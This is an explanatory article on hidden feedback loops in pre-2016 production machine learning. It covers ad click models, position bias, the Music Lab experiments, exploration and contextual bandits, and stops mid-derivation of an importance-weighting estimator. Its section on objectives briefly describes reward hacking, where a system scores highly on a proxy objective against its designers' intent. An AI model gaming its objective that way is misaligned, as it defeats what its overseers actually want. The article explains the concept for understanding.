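# Hidden feedback loops in production machine learning before 2016, and what the 2016 AI safety agenda took from them

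## How an ad system produces the data it learns from

A feedback loop, in machine learning, is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the world and so change the data or scores it later learns from. Such loops arise wherever a program learns from people's reactions to its own choices, whether it ranks search results by past clicks, picks headlines for a news site or recommends books in a shop. Search advertising supplies some of the most detailed early accounts, partly because so much money depended on it. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, estimated its revenue at 25 billion dollars a year or more, the vast majority of what Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing earned from search.

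An ad system selects which ads people see, and people can click only on ads they see. The system learns what to show next from the record of those clicks, so the data it learns from depends on what it showed before. Following a single search page from the query to the payment, and then the click back into the data, shows where this matters.

### From the query to the payment

An advertiser writes a short ad, picks keywords and a rule for how closely a user's query must match them, and sets a bid, the most it will pay for one click. The advertiser pays only when a user clicks. When a user types a query, the search company's placement engine immediately runs an auction. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of Bing's ad placement, describes the steps.

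The engine first collects the eligible ads, those whose keywords match the query, together with their bids. A statistical model, the click model, then estimates the probability that this user will click each ad in each position on the page, given the query, the user's profile, the date and the time. The engine multiplies the bid *b* by the estimated click probability *q* to get the ad's rank-score for that position, *r* = *b* × *q*. Since the advertiser pays per click, the rank-score is roughly the money that the search company can expect from showing the ad there.

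The engine then chooses the ad layout with the largest total rank-score over the page, subject to a reserve, the minimum rank-score that an ad needs to appear in a given position. Other rules also apply, such as not showing two ads from one advertiser at once. If no ad clears the reserve, the page shows no ads. Reserves matter most in the prominent positions that the Bing engineers called the mainline, where users notice ads more and irrelevant ads annoy them more.

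The auction uses the generalised second-price rule, under which an advertiser whose ad is clicked pays the smallest bid that would have left the outcome unchanged.

In a simplified hypothetical auction, three advertisers compete for two positions, and each ad has the same estimated click probability in either position. Ad A bids $2.00 with an estimate of 5%, ad B bids $1.00 with 8%, and ad C bids $4.00 with 1%. Their rank-scores (bid times click probability) are 10, 8 and 4 cents. With a reserve of 6 cents, A takes the first position, B takes the second, and C does not appear, although its bid is the highest. A click on A costs its advertiser $1.60, because $1.60 × 5% equals B's 8 cents. A click on B costs 75 cents, the bid at which B would just meet the reserve. The click model's estimates therefore affect both which ads appear and what advertisers pay. If the model had estimated 3% for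 C, C's rank-score would have been 12 cents and it would have taken the first position.

By the time of the Bing study, the rank-score was no longer a plain product. Engineers had added terms for user satisfaction and ad relevance, which came from further statistical models. The basic structure is still recognisable today. In the worked example in Google's *About Ad Rank*, seven advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10, -10, -30 and -35. An ad needs at least 0 to appear anywhere and 40 to appear at the top, so two ads appear at the top, two appear lower down and three don't appear. A bid times a probability can never be negative, so the score must include other factors, and Google lists ad quality and the context of the search among them. The minimum is also no longer fixed. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the system sets it at each auction, higher for better positions and for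 lower-quality ads.

### From the click to the next click model

Each time the system shows an ad, it records the query, the ad, the context, and a label for whether the user clicked. The click model learns from these records. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes this process at Google, where the model made predictions billions of times a day and took in new clicks and non-clicks as a stream. In the simplest version of the learning step, the model has a numerical weight for every feature of a record, such as a word in the query or in the ad, and computes a click probability *p* from the weights of the features present. It then observes the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and shifts those same weights in proportion to *y* − *p*. If the estimate was 5%, a click raises the weights in proportion to 0.95, and a non-click lowers them in proportion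 to 0.05.

The updated model produces the estimates for the next auctions, the auctions decide which ads appear, and the records of those ads become the model's next training data. In 2010, Graepel and colleagues noted that the output of Bing's click model in effect determines which ads are in its future training sample. In their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data.

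Most textbook machine learning has no such loop. Bottou and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where someone collects and labels photographs and a classifier guesses the labels. The classifier's guess doesn't change what is in the photograph, so anyone with a new classifier can run it on the old photographs and count the errors to learn how well it would have done. The same procedure fails for ads because there is no record of how a user would have responded to a page they never saw. The engineers know how their auction works because they wrote it, but they don't know the function that turns a page into clicks.

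In the example, the log has labels for A and B but none for C. A label of 0 records a non-click, which is evidence that an ad did not appeal, whereas C has no *y*, so *y* − *p* is undefined. The estimate for C may still change a little, because C shares features, such as a keyword, with ads that did appear, and users' responses to one ad are evidence about similar ads on similar queries. But the log has no information about whatever is unique to C.

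If the click model overrates an ad, the ad is shown and the lack of clicks lowers its estimate, but an underrated ad stays off the page, so its estimate doesn't change. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) gives an example in which three ads have equal bids. The system keeps showing the one with the highest predicted click-through rate (the share of displays that users click), so the underestimates of the other two have little chance of correction. The paper's remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing items that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. According to *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018), a click model would learn best from a large sample drawn uniformly at random from all ads, queries and positions. A search company would not collect such a sample,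 because it shows ads to earn revenue.

Logged ad data can have large gaps. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) uses a real log of 35 million training events and about 880,000 ads, or about 40 events per ad on average, before dividing them by the page on which the ad appeared. Many ads in the later test data were absent from the training data because the stock of ads keeps changing, so a feedback loop does not cause every gap. But a new ad gets labels only after it is displayed, and whether it is displayed depends on an estimate made without any labels for that ad.

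Clicks are a harder case here than purchases because nobody can click an ad that was not shown, so a click model has no clicks to learn from when the ad did not appear. A person may buy a product without having seen an ad for it, so purchase records can cover that case. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) uses such purchases by training on the whole population of users instead of only those who saw or clicked an ad. It reports that in real campaigns, usually more than 90% of the actions advertisers wanted came without any earlier display of the advertiser's ads.

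### Positive, negative, wanted and unwanted feedback

Engineers call feedback negative when it corrects a deviation and positive when it enlarges one, whether or not the effect is desirable. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns off the heating in a room that is too warm. Negative feedback is also useful in an ad system, where an overrated ad loses its place because users ignore it. An underrated ad that never appears strictly gets neither kind of feedback. Its error does not grow, but the loop that would correct it is open because the system collects no data on how users respond to the ad.

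The layout of a page can create positive feedback by turning a small advantage into a larger one. Some of an item's clicks come from where and how prominently it appears rather than from its appeal, which is called the position effect. Suppose two ads with equal bids would each draw clicks on 4% of displays in the lower position, and the upper position doubles that rate. If the first ad's estimated click rate is slightly higher by chance, it goes on top and draws 8%, while the other draws 4%. A click model that ignores position will then rate the first ad twice as good, however much data it collects. Even if the second ad were better, drawing 5% in the lower position, it would still trail. One defence is to split the estimate into a factor for the position and a factor for the ad, as Bottou and colleagues do, so that clicks due to position do not count as merit.

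An ad system is meant to learn from its users, and it needs this feedback loop because tastes, seasons and campaigns change. A click model that stopped taking in new clicks would become outdated. The unwanted loop is the one in which the system learns from its own past choices, and treats the lack of clicks on ads it withheld, or the many clicks on ads it favoured, as a fact about users. Both loops use the same log, so they are hard to tell apart. Each recorded click depends on both the user's behaviour and an earlier model's decision to show the ad, and the two effects can't be separated using the log unless someone arranged the displays to make that possible.

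### Three loops and their speeds

Bottou and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops in ad placement, one that runs through the training data and two that run through people.

In the user loop, people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads altogether or switch to a competing search engine. Later queries then come from fewer or less attentive users, and click-through rates fall for good ads as well as bad ones. In the advertiser loop, advertisers raise or lower their bids based on how many clicks they get and what those clicks cost. A change in the click model alters both quantities, so it eventually alters the bids that enter the same auction.

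The training loop is the fastest of these loops, since a model of the kind that McMahan and colleagues describe updates as clicks come in. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes ad systems in which a positive label may still arrive after a long and random delay. If a system counts every display as a negative example until the positive label arrives, it underestimates the click-through rate, and the ad can lose its place in the auction.

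The user and advertiser loops are slower than the training loop. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page shifts the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers by a tiny amount. Bottou and colleagues estimate that these shifts take a few weeks to add up to a measurable effect. The most active advertisers probably try small variations of their bids and keep what works, while others leave a bid alone for a long time and then change it abruptly when their return on investment shifts. An experiment that lasts a few days can therefore detect the training loop and miss the other two entirely.

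Each loop had some theory of its own before anyone tried to analyze them together. Auction theory describes how advertisers respond to the rules of an auction, and bandit theory describes how to divide trials between options that look good and options that are little known. Both rest on simplifying assumptions, and Bottou and colleagues judged that neither fully described a working ad system.

### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

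An objective is the quantity a system's designers set it to maximise or minimise. A proxy is a measurement used in place of something the designers care about but cannot measure cheaply or soon enough. Reward is the corresponding term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the result.

An ad system has objectives at several levels. The click model is trained to minimise prediction error, the auction maximises the total rank-score of a single page, and the company wants revenue over years, which depends on users and advertisers returning. Graepel and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy measures for the click model are only a proxy for how the whole system performs, and that users, advertisers and the search engine have different and even contradictory goals for it.

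Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) takes the law from economics and explains it as a correlation that breaks down under strong optimisation. For example, clicks are a reasonable sign that an ad is useful as long as nobody is trying to produce them. Once clicks help an ad win a place, an advertiser has a motive to write a deceptive ad that draws many clicks and leads to a spam site. The Bing study mentions advertisers who did this sort of thing. A related term, reward hacking, means scoring highly on the formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's intent.

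The early period ends in 2016 because feedback loops then became part of a research agenda for AI safety. Until then, the literature on loops in ad systems came largely from people who built such systems and wanted to predict clicks, protect revenue and keep their software working. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents in machine learning generally, with a fictional cleaning robot as their running example. They listed feedback loops as one of six sources of reward hacking, and their example was an ad placement algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type.

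## Popularity that feeds itself: search results, music charts and ads, 2004 to 2009

A feedback loop can amplify popularity only if prominence brings an item extra clicks and those clicks make it more prominent. Between 2004 and 2008, researchers measured both steps in web search, in search advertising and in an experimental music chart. Most of them were studying how to interpret clicks on search results, how new web pages gain readers, or why hit songs are hard to predict, rather than faults in learning systems.

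### What a high position adds

A good search engine puts its best results at the top, so the top result may draw the most clicks because it is the best, because it is at the top, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the order without telling users. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, did this with Google's results and recorded where people looked.

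In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In the second phase, 22 students answered the same questions, and a server between their browsers and Google rearranged some of the pages. Some students saw Google's own order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None suspected that the results had been rearranged. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked.

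The key comparison uses pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. With Google's own order, the first result got 19 of 20 clicks when the judges preferred it, but the second got only 2 of 7 when they preferred that one. If position had no influence, the better result should have got about the same share of clicks in both cases. On the swapped pages, the better result similarly got 15 of 16 clicks when it was on top and 7 of 17 when it was second. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, since the students seemed to rely on Google's judgement over their own. The counts are small and come from fewer than two dozen students, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

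Clicks also depended on the quality of the rest of the page. On the reversed pages, students clicked results that the judges rated lower. Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed treating a click as evidence only that a result looked better than the others the user had considered. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the system should infer that the third is better than the second. In the first phase, such inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. The judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, and guessing would have matched their preferences 50% of the time.

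This rule is useful in a feedback loop because it counts only clicks that go against the existing order. The opposite inference, that a clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it, mostly confirms the engine's existing ranking. Joachims and colleagues calculated that this inference would look 62.4% accurate even if users always clicked the first link.

Ads have the same problem, and clicks on them fall by as much as 90% from the highest position to the lowest. Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007), in *Predicting Clicks*, who worked at Microsoft, wrote the split between an ad factor and a position factor, which Bottou and colleagues also used, as a product:

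P(click | ad, position) = P(click | ad, seen) × P(seen | position)

An engineer can estimate the second factor by showing the same ad in several positions. Suppose an ad gets 10 clicks from 1,000 displays in a position that a fifth of users look at. Its raw click-through rate is 1%, but only about 200 people saw it, so about 5% of those who saw it clicked.

Richardson and colleagues were mainly concerned with new ads. An ad with a true click rate of 5% must be shown about 1,000 times before the system can be 85% confident that its estimate is within one percentage point. Until then, which ads appear high on the page can depend on luck. They trained a model on data from more than a million ads by 10,000 advertisers. It predicted an ad's click rate from features such as its wording, the page it led to and the click rates of other advertisers' ads on related keywords. Its error was about 30%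 lower than the error from assuming the average rate for every ad. After 50 to 100 views, an ad's own clicks were about as informative as the model's prediction.

The data also reflected the ad system's earlier choices. Ads with more than 1,000 views had an average click rate over 40% higher than ads with at least 100 views. Richardson and colleagues explained that the system would not have shown an ad it rated poorly so many times. They also tried giving more weight to ads with more views, which should have helped because those click rates were measured more precisely. The predictions got worse, which they attributed in a footnote to "the inherent bias that more views implies a better ad". Sculley and colleagues named this a direct feedback loop eight years later.

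The two-factor split assumes that an ad someone has seen is equally attractive in every position, which is hard to reconcile with the trust bias in the eye-tracking study. It also assumes that the chance of seeing an ad does not depend on the other ads. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested assumptions of this kind for ordinary search results by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording the change in clicks. They compared four explanations of the position effect. Simple ones, in which some users click the top result indiscriminately or attention fades down the page, fitted poorly. The cascade model, in which a user reads from the top and leaves at the first worthwhile result, best explained clicks in the first few positions.

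In the cascade model, users read results from the top down and stop at the first one they click, so a result's clicks depend on the results above it. Suppose 50% of the people who read result A click it, and 20% of those who read result B click it. With A on top, A gets clicks from 50% of users and B from 20% of the remaining half, or 10%. With B on top, B gets clicks from 20% of users and A from 50% of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Moving from first to second place halves B's clicks but reduces A's by only a fifth, so no single correction factor for the second position is right for both.

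Engineers are still refining such corrections. In *Generalized Position-Based Model*, Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns a weight for each position, and test how well it works when the position effects it starts from are wrong.

### A toy model of when a lead grows

A position effect alone gives an item a one-off advantage. Whether that advantage grows depends on how strongly the item's popularity affects its prominence. A toy model, not taken from any of the studies in this section, shows this dependence.

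Two equally good ads share all the clicks. If the first ad has a share *s* of the clicks in one round, its share in the next round is

*s*^*k* / (*s*^*k* + (1 − *s*)^*k*)

The exponent *k* measures how strongly the system and its users together reward popularity. Each round raises the ratio of the two shares to the power *k*. A lead of 55% to 45% is a ratio of 1.22. With *k* = 2, the ratio is squared in each round and grows to 1.49, 2.23, 4.98 and 24.8. With *k* = 0.5, each round takes the square root, and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

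| Round | Share with *k* = 2 | Share with *k* = 1 | Share with *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.503 |

If *k* is above 1, the loop turns an accidental lead into a near-monopoly. If *k* is exactly 1, the lead lasts but does not grow, and if *k* is below 1, the loop corrects it.

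Real clicks are partly random, so a lead can arise by chance. With *k* = 1 and random clicks, the process resembles Pólya's urn, a classical probability model. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of red settles down, but at a different value each time the experiment runs. For stronger feedback, *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze et al., 2007) cites a result by Drinea and colleagues that when balls fall into bins with positive feedback, one bin quickly gets far more balls than the others.

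Now suppose ad B is better: users who see it are 1.25 times as likely to click it as ad A, so each round also multiplies the ratio of B's clicks to A's by 1.25. Suppose too that B starts behind, with 40% of the clicks. With *k* = 1, B's share rises to 45%, 51%, 57% and 62%, and keeps rising, so an accidental early lead lasts only if the ads are equally good. With *k* = 0.5, B ends up at 61% wherever it starts. With *k* = 2, B falls to 36%, 28%, 16% and 4% even though it is the better ad, but it would have won if it had started above 44.4%. Strong feedback can therefore lock in a worse ad if its early lead is large enough to outweigh the difference in quality.

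The smooth formula ignores the layout of a real page. In the earlier example, two ads fill two positions and the upper position doubles clicks, so the leader's advantage is at most two to one. On a query where many ads compete for those two positions, the same click model can push an ad that falls behind off the page altogether.

### The dispute over search engines and new pages

The web gave researchers a large natural case of popularity that feeds itself. Google's early ranking relied on PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links to a page and the scores of the linking pages. People can link only to pages they have found, and many find pages through search engines. A highly ranked page may therefore collect more links and rise further, while a new page stays unknown. Frieze et al. called this a "virtuous circle of limelight".

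Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for signs that popularity feeds itself by downloading 154 web sites twice, seven months apart. They counted the links to the 7.8 million pages known at both dates. The 20% of pages that had the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none.

The top pages' large share of new links does not by itself show a runaway feedback loop. Links were very unevenly spread to begin with, so the top pages would have gained most of the new ones even if growth had been strictly proportional to existing links (the *k* = 1 case). Growth relative to the starting number of links is a better test, and by that measure pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew faster than the top fifth. Cho and Roy also acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the pattern came from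 search engines, because nobody could observe the same web without search engines.

They therefore compared two theoretical models. In the first, people find pages only by following links at random, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, which is the fraction of web users who like it. In the second, people find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. Logs from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks are proportional to a result's rank to the power −3/2, and a crawl of about 100 million pages suggested that rank is proportional to PageRank to the power −3/2. Multiplying the exponents makes visits proportional to popularity to the power 9/4. A page that 90% of users like therefore gets 9 times the visits of a page that 10% like under the first model, and about 140 times under the second.

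These exponents play the same role as *k* in the toy model, and the gap between 1 and 2.25 has a large effect on new pages. Cho and Roy imagined a page that every visitor likes but that only one user in 100 million already likes at the start. It became popular within 25 units of time when people followed links, but took 1,650 units, 66 times as long, when they relied on search. With search, it stayed obscure for nearly all of that time and then became popular almost at once. Users in this model go on liking the page once they have found it, so strong feedback delays a good page's popularity but never prevents it.

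The factor of 66 depends heavily on the starting point. Using one user in ten million in the same equations, instead of one in 100 million, cuts the time under search from 1,650 units to about 93. Following links then takes about 23 units, so search is about four times slower. The model supports the claim that ranking by popularity slows new pages down, but it does not establish by how much.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the prediction against web traffic. They took the number of links to 28,164 sites from Yahoo and estimated the sites' traffic from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. They re-estimated the search model's exponent from their own data and got 1.8, where Cho and Roy had 2.25. Random link-following would give an exponent of 1. Measured traffic rose more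 slowly with links than any of these exponents predicted. No single exponent fitted the whole range, but an exponent of about 0.8 fitted part of it. At that exponent, a site with ten times as many links has about 6 times as much traffic, whereas the search model predicts 63 to 178 times as much.

Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for specific things. Cho and Roy's calculation treated the search engine as returning one list of pages in the same order every time. A real query returns only matching pages, so a little-known page about an unusual subject may come first. Fortunato and colleagues estimated that clicks are inversely proportional to rank raised to the power 1.6. The first page in a list of a million would therefore get about 4 billion times as many clicks as the last, but in a list of ten only about 40 times as many. In their simulation of 4.5 million queries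 with realistic numbers of results, traffic matched the measurements over four orders of magnitude.

From this they concluded that search engines make web traffic less concentrated than following links would. The measurements are good evidence against an exponent near 2 for the web as a whole. The comparison with a web without search is weaker, because that web existed only as a theoretical baseline. The traffic figures covered all visits, including those from bookmarks and links, and came from toolbar users who may not be representative. Fortunato and colleagues also mention another possible interpretation, that good search engines leave people less motivated to link to pages that are already popular. A single snapshot of links and traffic also can't show how either one grows.

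The two results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Cho and Roy noted that their assumption of a fixed list was unrealistic for search in general, and suggested reading the model as a description of the pages returned for one query, such as "XML". Popular pages could become entrenched within such a query while the variety of queries spreads traffic across the web. Similarly, in search advertising, many advertisers may compete for a common keyword, where an early lead matters a great deal, while an ad on a rare keyword may have hardly any competitors. An average over the whole system can therefore hide a runaway feedback loop on the busiest queries.

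### Parallel worlds in a music market

Neither side could rerun the web's history to see whether the same pages would become popular again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to run this kind of test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their web site, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants, who chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them.

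The researchers assigned some visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the eight worlds repeated the same process with the same songs and similar people. The researchers used the independent group's downloads to measure quality, meaning only how much people liked a song without knowing what others had chosen.

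In the first of two experiments, with 7,149 participants, the site showed the songs in a grid in random order, and download counts were the only social signal. In the second, with 7,192 participants, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. This layout added a position effect to the information about popularity, much as a search engine or an ad auction does.

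In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts than in the independent group. Outcomes were also less predictable, because the same song could end up with quite different market shares in different worlds. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column than with the grid. Since every world had the same songs, the differences between worlds must have come from participants' early choices and the effect of the visible counts on later choices.

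Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. In a 2007 *New York Times Magazine* article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Watts also wrote that a song among the top five in quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing among the top five in success.

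The toy model with unequal ads has a similar pattern: when feedback is strong, only a large difference in quality outweighs an early accident. The match is partial, because an exponent well above 1 would eventually have given nearly all the downloads to one song, which did not happen in any of the worlds. The results look more like feedback close to *k* = 1, where random early choices have lasting effects but don't lead to monopoly. The length of the experiment limits this comparison, since a lead that grows slowly toward monopoly looks much like a stable one for the first several hundred visitors.

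*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up experiment, tested whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. Salganik and Watts again let people download songs by unknown bands, this time with 12,207 participants. After a chart had formed, they inverted it for some of the worlds, giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular, the second most popular that of the second least popular, and so on. Later visitors saw the false counts and added their own downloads to them.

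For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so the chart did not stay fully inverted. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

A later analysis of the original Music Lab data suggests why good songs could recover. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only the decision to listen. Popularity worked much like position in Richardson and colleagues' formula. It changed the chance that someone would try a song, but whether they then downloaded it depended on the song itself. The few people who tried a good song at the bottom of the chart were therefore still likely to download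 it.

The recovery depended on the few visitors who listened to songs near the bottom of the chart, which they could do because the site never removed a song for being unpopular. An ad left off the page can't recover this way, however good it is, unless the system deliberately shows it to someone, for example by randomising part of the ranking.

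## Randomised exploration as a remedy, 2005 to 2011

A system that always shows the item with the highest estimated click rate can keep showing the wrong one indefinitely. Suppose two ads compete for a single place on a page. Users click ad A on 4% of its displays and ad B on 5%, and the system has shown each of them 100 times. B is better, but it has about a 12% chance of getting two clicks or fewer in those displays. If B has two clicks and A has four, the system shows A from then on. A's estimate settles near 4%, while B's stays at 2% however much traffic arrives, because the system collects no new evidence about B.

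Now suppose that the system picks one of the two ads at random on 10% of page views, and shows the ad with the higher estimated click rate on the rest. Over 10,000 views, B appears about 500 times even while its estimate is lower than A's, and gets about 25 clicks. Its estimate rises to 27 clicks in 600 displays, or 4.5%, and overtakes A's. After that, A still appears on 5% of views, which loses about 5 clicks per 10,000 views, whereas a system that always shows A loses 100.

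### Unseen pages in the search results

In web search, the neglected items were new pages. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed moving a few of them up the results at random. Cho and Roy, both members of that group, had earlier calculated how long ranking by popularity delays a good new page in becoming popular.

In the scheme Pandey and colleagues proposed, the search engine shuffles the matching pages that no monitored user has visited and ranks the rest by popularity. It then fills the list from the top, taking the next shuffled page with probability *r* and the next popular page otherwise. They recommended *r* = 0.1, so that about one result in ten is a shuffled page. They also suggested keeping the top result out of the randomisation, because for some queries users expect one correct answer there.

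They chose these settings by simulating a topic with 10,000 pages and 1,000 users who made 1,000 visits a day. They measured the average quality of the pages users visited over a long period, which reflects both the gain from finding good pages early and the loss from pushing other good pages down. Under strict popularity ranking, most high-quality pages were almost unseen for most of their existence, but some randomness made them widely known for most of it. This benefit disappeared when the average page received 1,000 visits a day, because users found the good pages anyway.

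Pandey and colleagues also ran a live test on a web site of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. As in Music Lab, they split visitors into groups at random, and each group's "funny" votes determined its own ranking. One of the two groups saw a strict popularity ranking. In the other group's ranking, the site inserted the items nobody had viewed, in random order, from position 21 down. Over the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the group with the inserted items.

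That result supports exploration in general more than the 10% recipe, which Pandey and colleagues tested only in simulation. Each condition also ran only once. The Music Lab worlds had shown that two runs of the same process can end up far apart, so some of the 60% may be luck.

### The contextual bandit

Ranking by popularity treats all visitors alike, but a news site or an ad system usually knows something about the person it is serving. Researchers model this situation as a contextual bandit. The name refers to the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and each possible choice is an arm with an unknown payout. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe a trial on a news site in three steps:

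1. The algorithm observes the context, which consists of features of the current user and of the available articles.
2. It chooses an article (the action) and receives a reward, which is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. It updates its rule for choosing, using that context, that action and that reward.

The algorithm never observes the reward that another article would have earned. Its regret is the expected number of clicks from always choosing the best article for each user, minus the expected number it gets. If it never explores, it risks the kind of permanent error described above, but if it always explores, it never uses what it has learned.

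The simplest compromise is epsilon-greedy, the method in the two-ad example. With probability ε the algorithm picks an article at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated click-through rate. The random picks don't depend on past results, so an article that has been shown thousands of times without a click is as likely to be chosen as one that has just arrived.

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, explores where it is uncertain. For each article it fits a linear model that predicts clicks from the user's features, and then gives the article a score:

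score = *x*ᵀ*θ* + *α* √(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*)

Here *x* is the list of the user's features and *θ* the article's fitted weights, so the first term is the estimated click probability. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A* starts as the identity matrix and grows by *xx*ᵀ each time the article appears, so the bonus shrinks as the article is shown to more similar users. The constant *α* sets the amount of exploration. LinUCB always shows the article with the highest score.

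If the only feature is a constant 1, the formula reduces to clicks/(*n* + 1) + *α*/√(*n* + 1) for an article with *n* displays. With *α* = 0.2, an article with 50 clicks in 999 displays scores 5.0% + 0.6% = 5.6%. A newer one with 4 clicks in 99 displays scores 4.0% + 2.0% = 6.0%, so LinUCB shows the newer one. If users keep clicking it 4% of the time, its score drops below 5.6% once it has had about 150 displays in total, and LinUCB shows the older article again.

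### The Yahoo front page

Li and colleagues tested these algorithms on the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that human editors selected. In May 2009 Yahoo highlighted a randomly chosen article on some page views. Li and colleagues used about 4.7 million of these views from 1 May to tune each algorithm, then ran it once on about 36 million views from 3 to 9 May. They condensed more than 1,000 facts about each user, such as age, location and past activity on Yahoo, into six numbers, five of which measured how closely the user matched each of five groups of people with similar tastes.

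They assumed that a site would explore on a small share of its traffic and show everyone else the article with the highest current estimated click-through rate. The table gives click-through rates for the larger group, as multiples of the rate from choosing articles at random. Yahoo kept the absolute rates secret.

| Algorithm | Uses user features | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
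|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Confidence bonus only (UCB) | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate model per article | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared by all articles | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The best known result is a 12.5% gain in clicks, from 1.596 with plain epsilon-greedy to 1.795 with LinUCB. Most of that gain came from user features, since epsilon-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. Without user features, the confidence bonus made no difference when data were plentiful, but it mattered when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, epsilon-greedy with features gained only 2.3% over the baseline, while the version of LinUCB that shares weights between articles gained 20.1%.

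Li and colleagues compared these algorithms by replaying the random log, without serving any live visitors. For each logged view, they gave the algorithm the user and the available articles as input, and it chose an article. If its choice matched the article that Yahoo had shown, they kept the view and updated the algorithm based on whether the user had clicked. Otherwise, they discarded the view and left the algorithm's state unchanged.

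This is a fair test because each user saw a randomly chosen article. With *K* articles, each view has a 1 in *K* chance of matching, regardless of the user or the algorithm's choice, so the kept views are a random sample of all views. An ordinary log would give a skewed sample. If the old system showed sports articles only to sports fans, a new rule that showed sports to everyone would be tested only on the fans' views, and would look far better than it was. Replay needs about *K* × *T* logged views to yield *T* usable ones, so with 20 articles, 36 million views would shrink to 1.8 million.

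Testing every candidate live would expose users to untried algorithms, and the results would be hard to compare because click rates vary over time. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), compared replay with live tests at Yahoo and reported that replay was accurate. It also cautions that, for an algorithm that learns as it goes, a longer log does not always make the estimate more precise.

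### Estimating a policy from another policy's log

Replay as described needs a log in which every article had an equal chance of being shown. Most systems that explore give a much larger chance to the article they rank highest. Importance weighting corrects for unequal chances, as long as the system records the propensity of each choice, which is the probability with which it made that choice.

Take a policy π, a rule that picks an action for each context. For a single view, suppose the action that π would have picked has propensity *p* and would earn reward *r*. With probability *p* the old system took that action, and the log contains *r*. Otherwise the log contains the outcome of some other action. Count *r*/*p* in the first case and 0 in the second. The average value is *p* × (*r*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *r*, which is the reward that π would have earned. Averaging over all *n* logged views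 gives the estimate

V(π) = (1/*n*) × the sum of *r*/*p* over the views where the log and π agree

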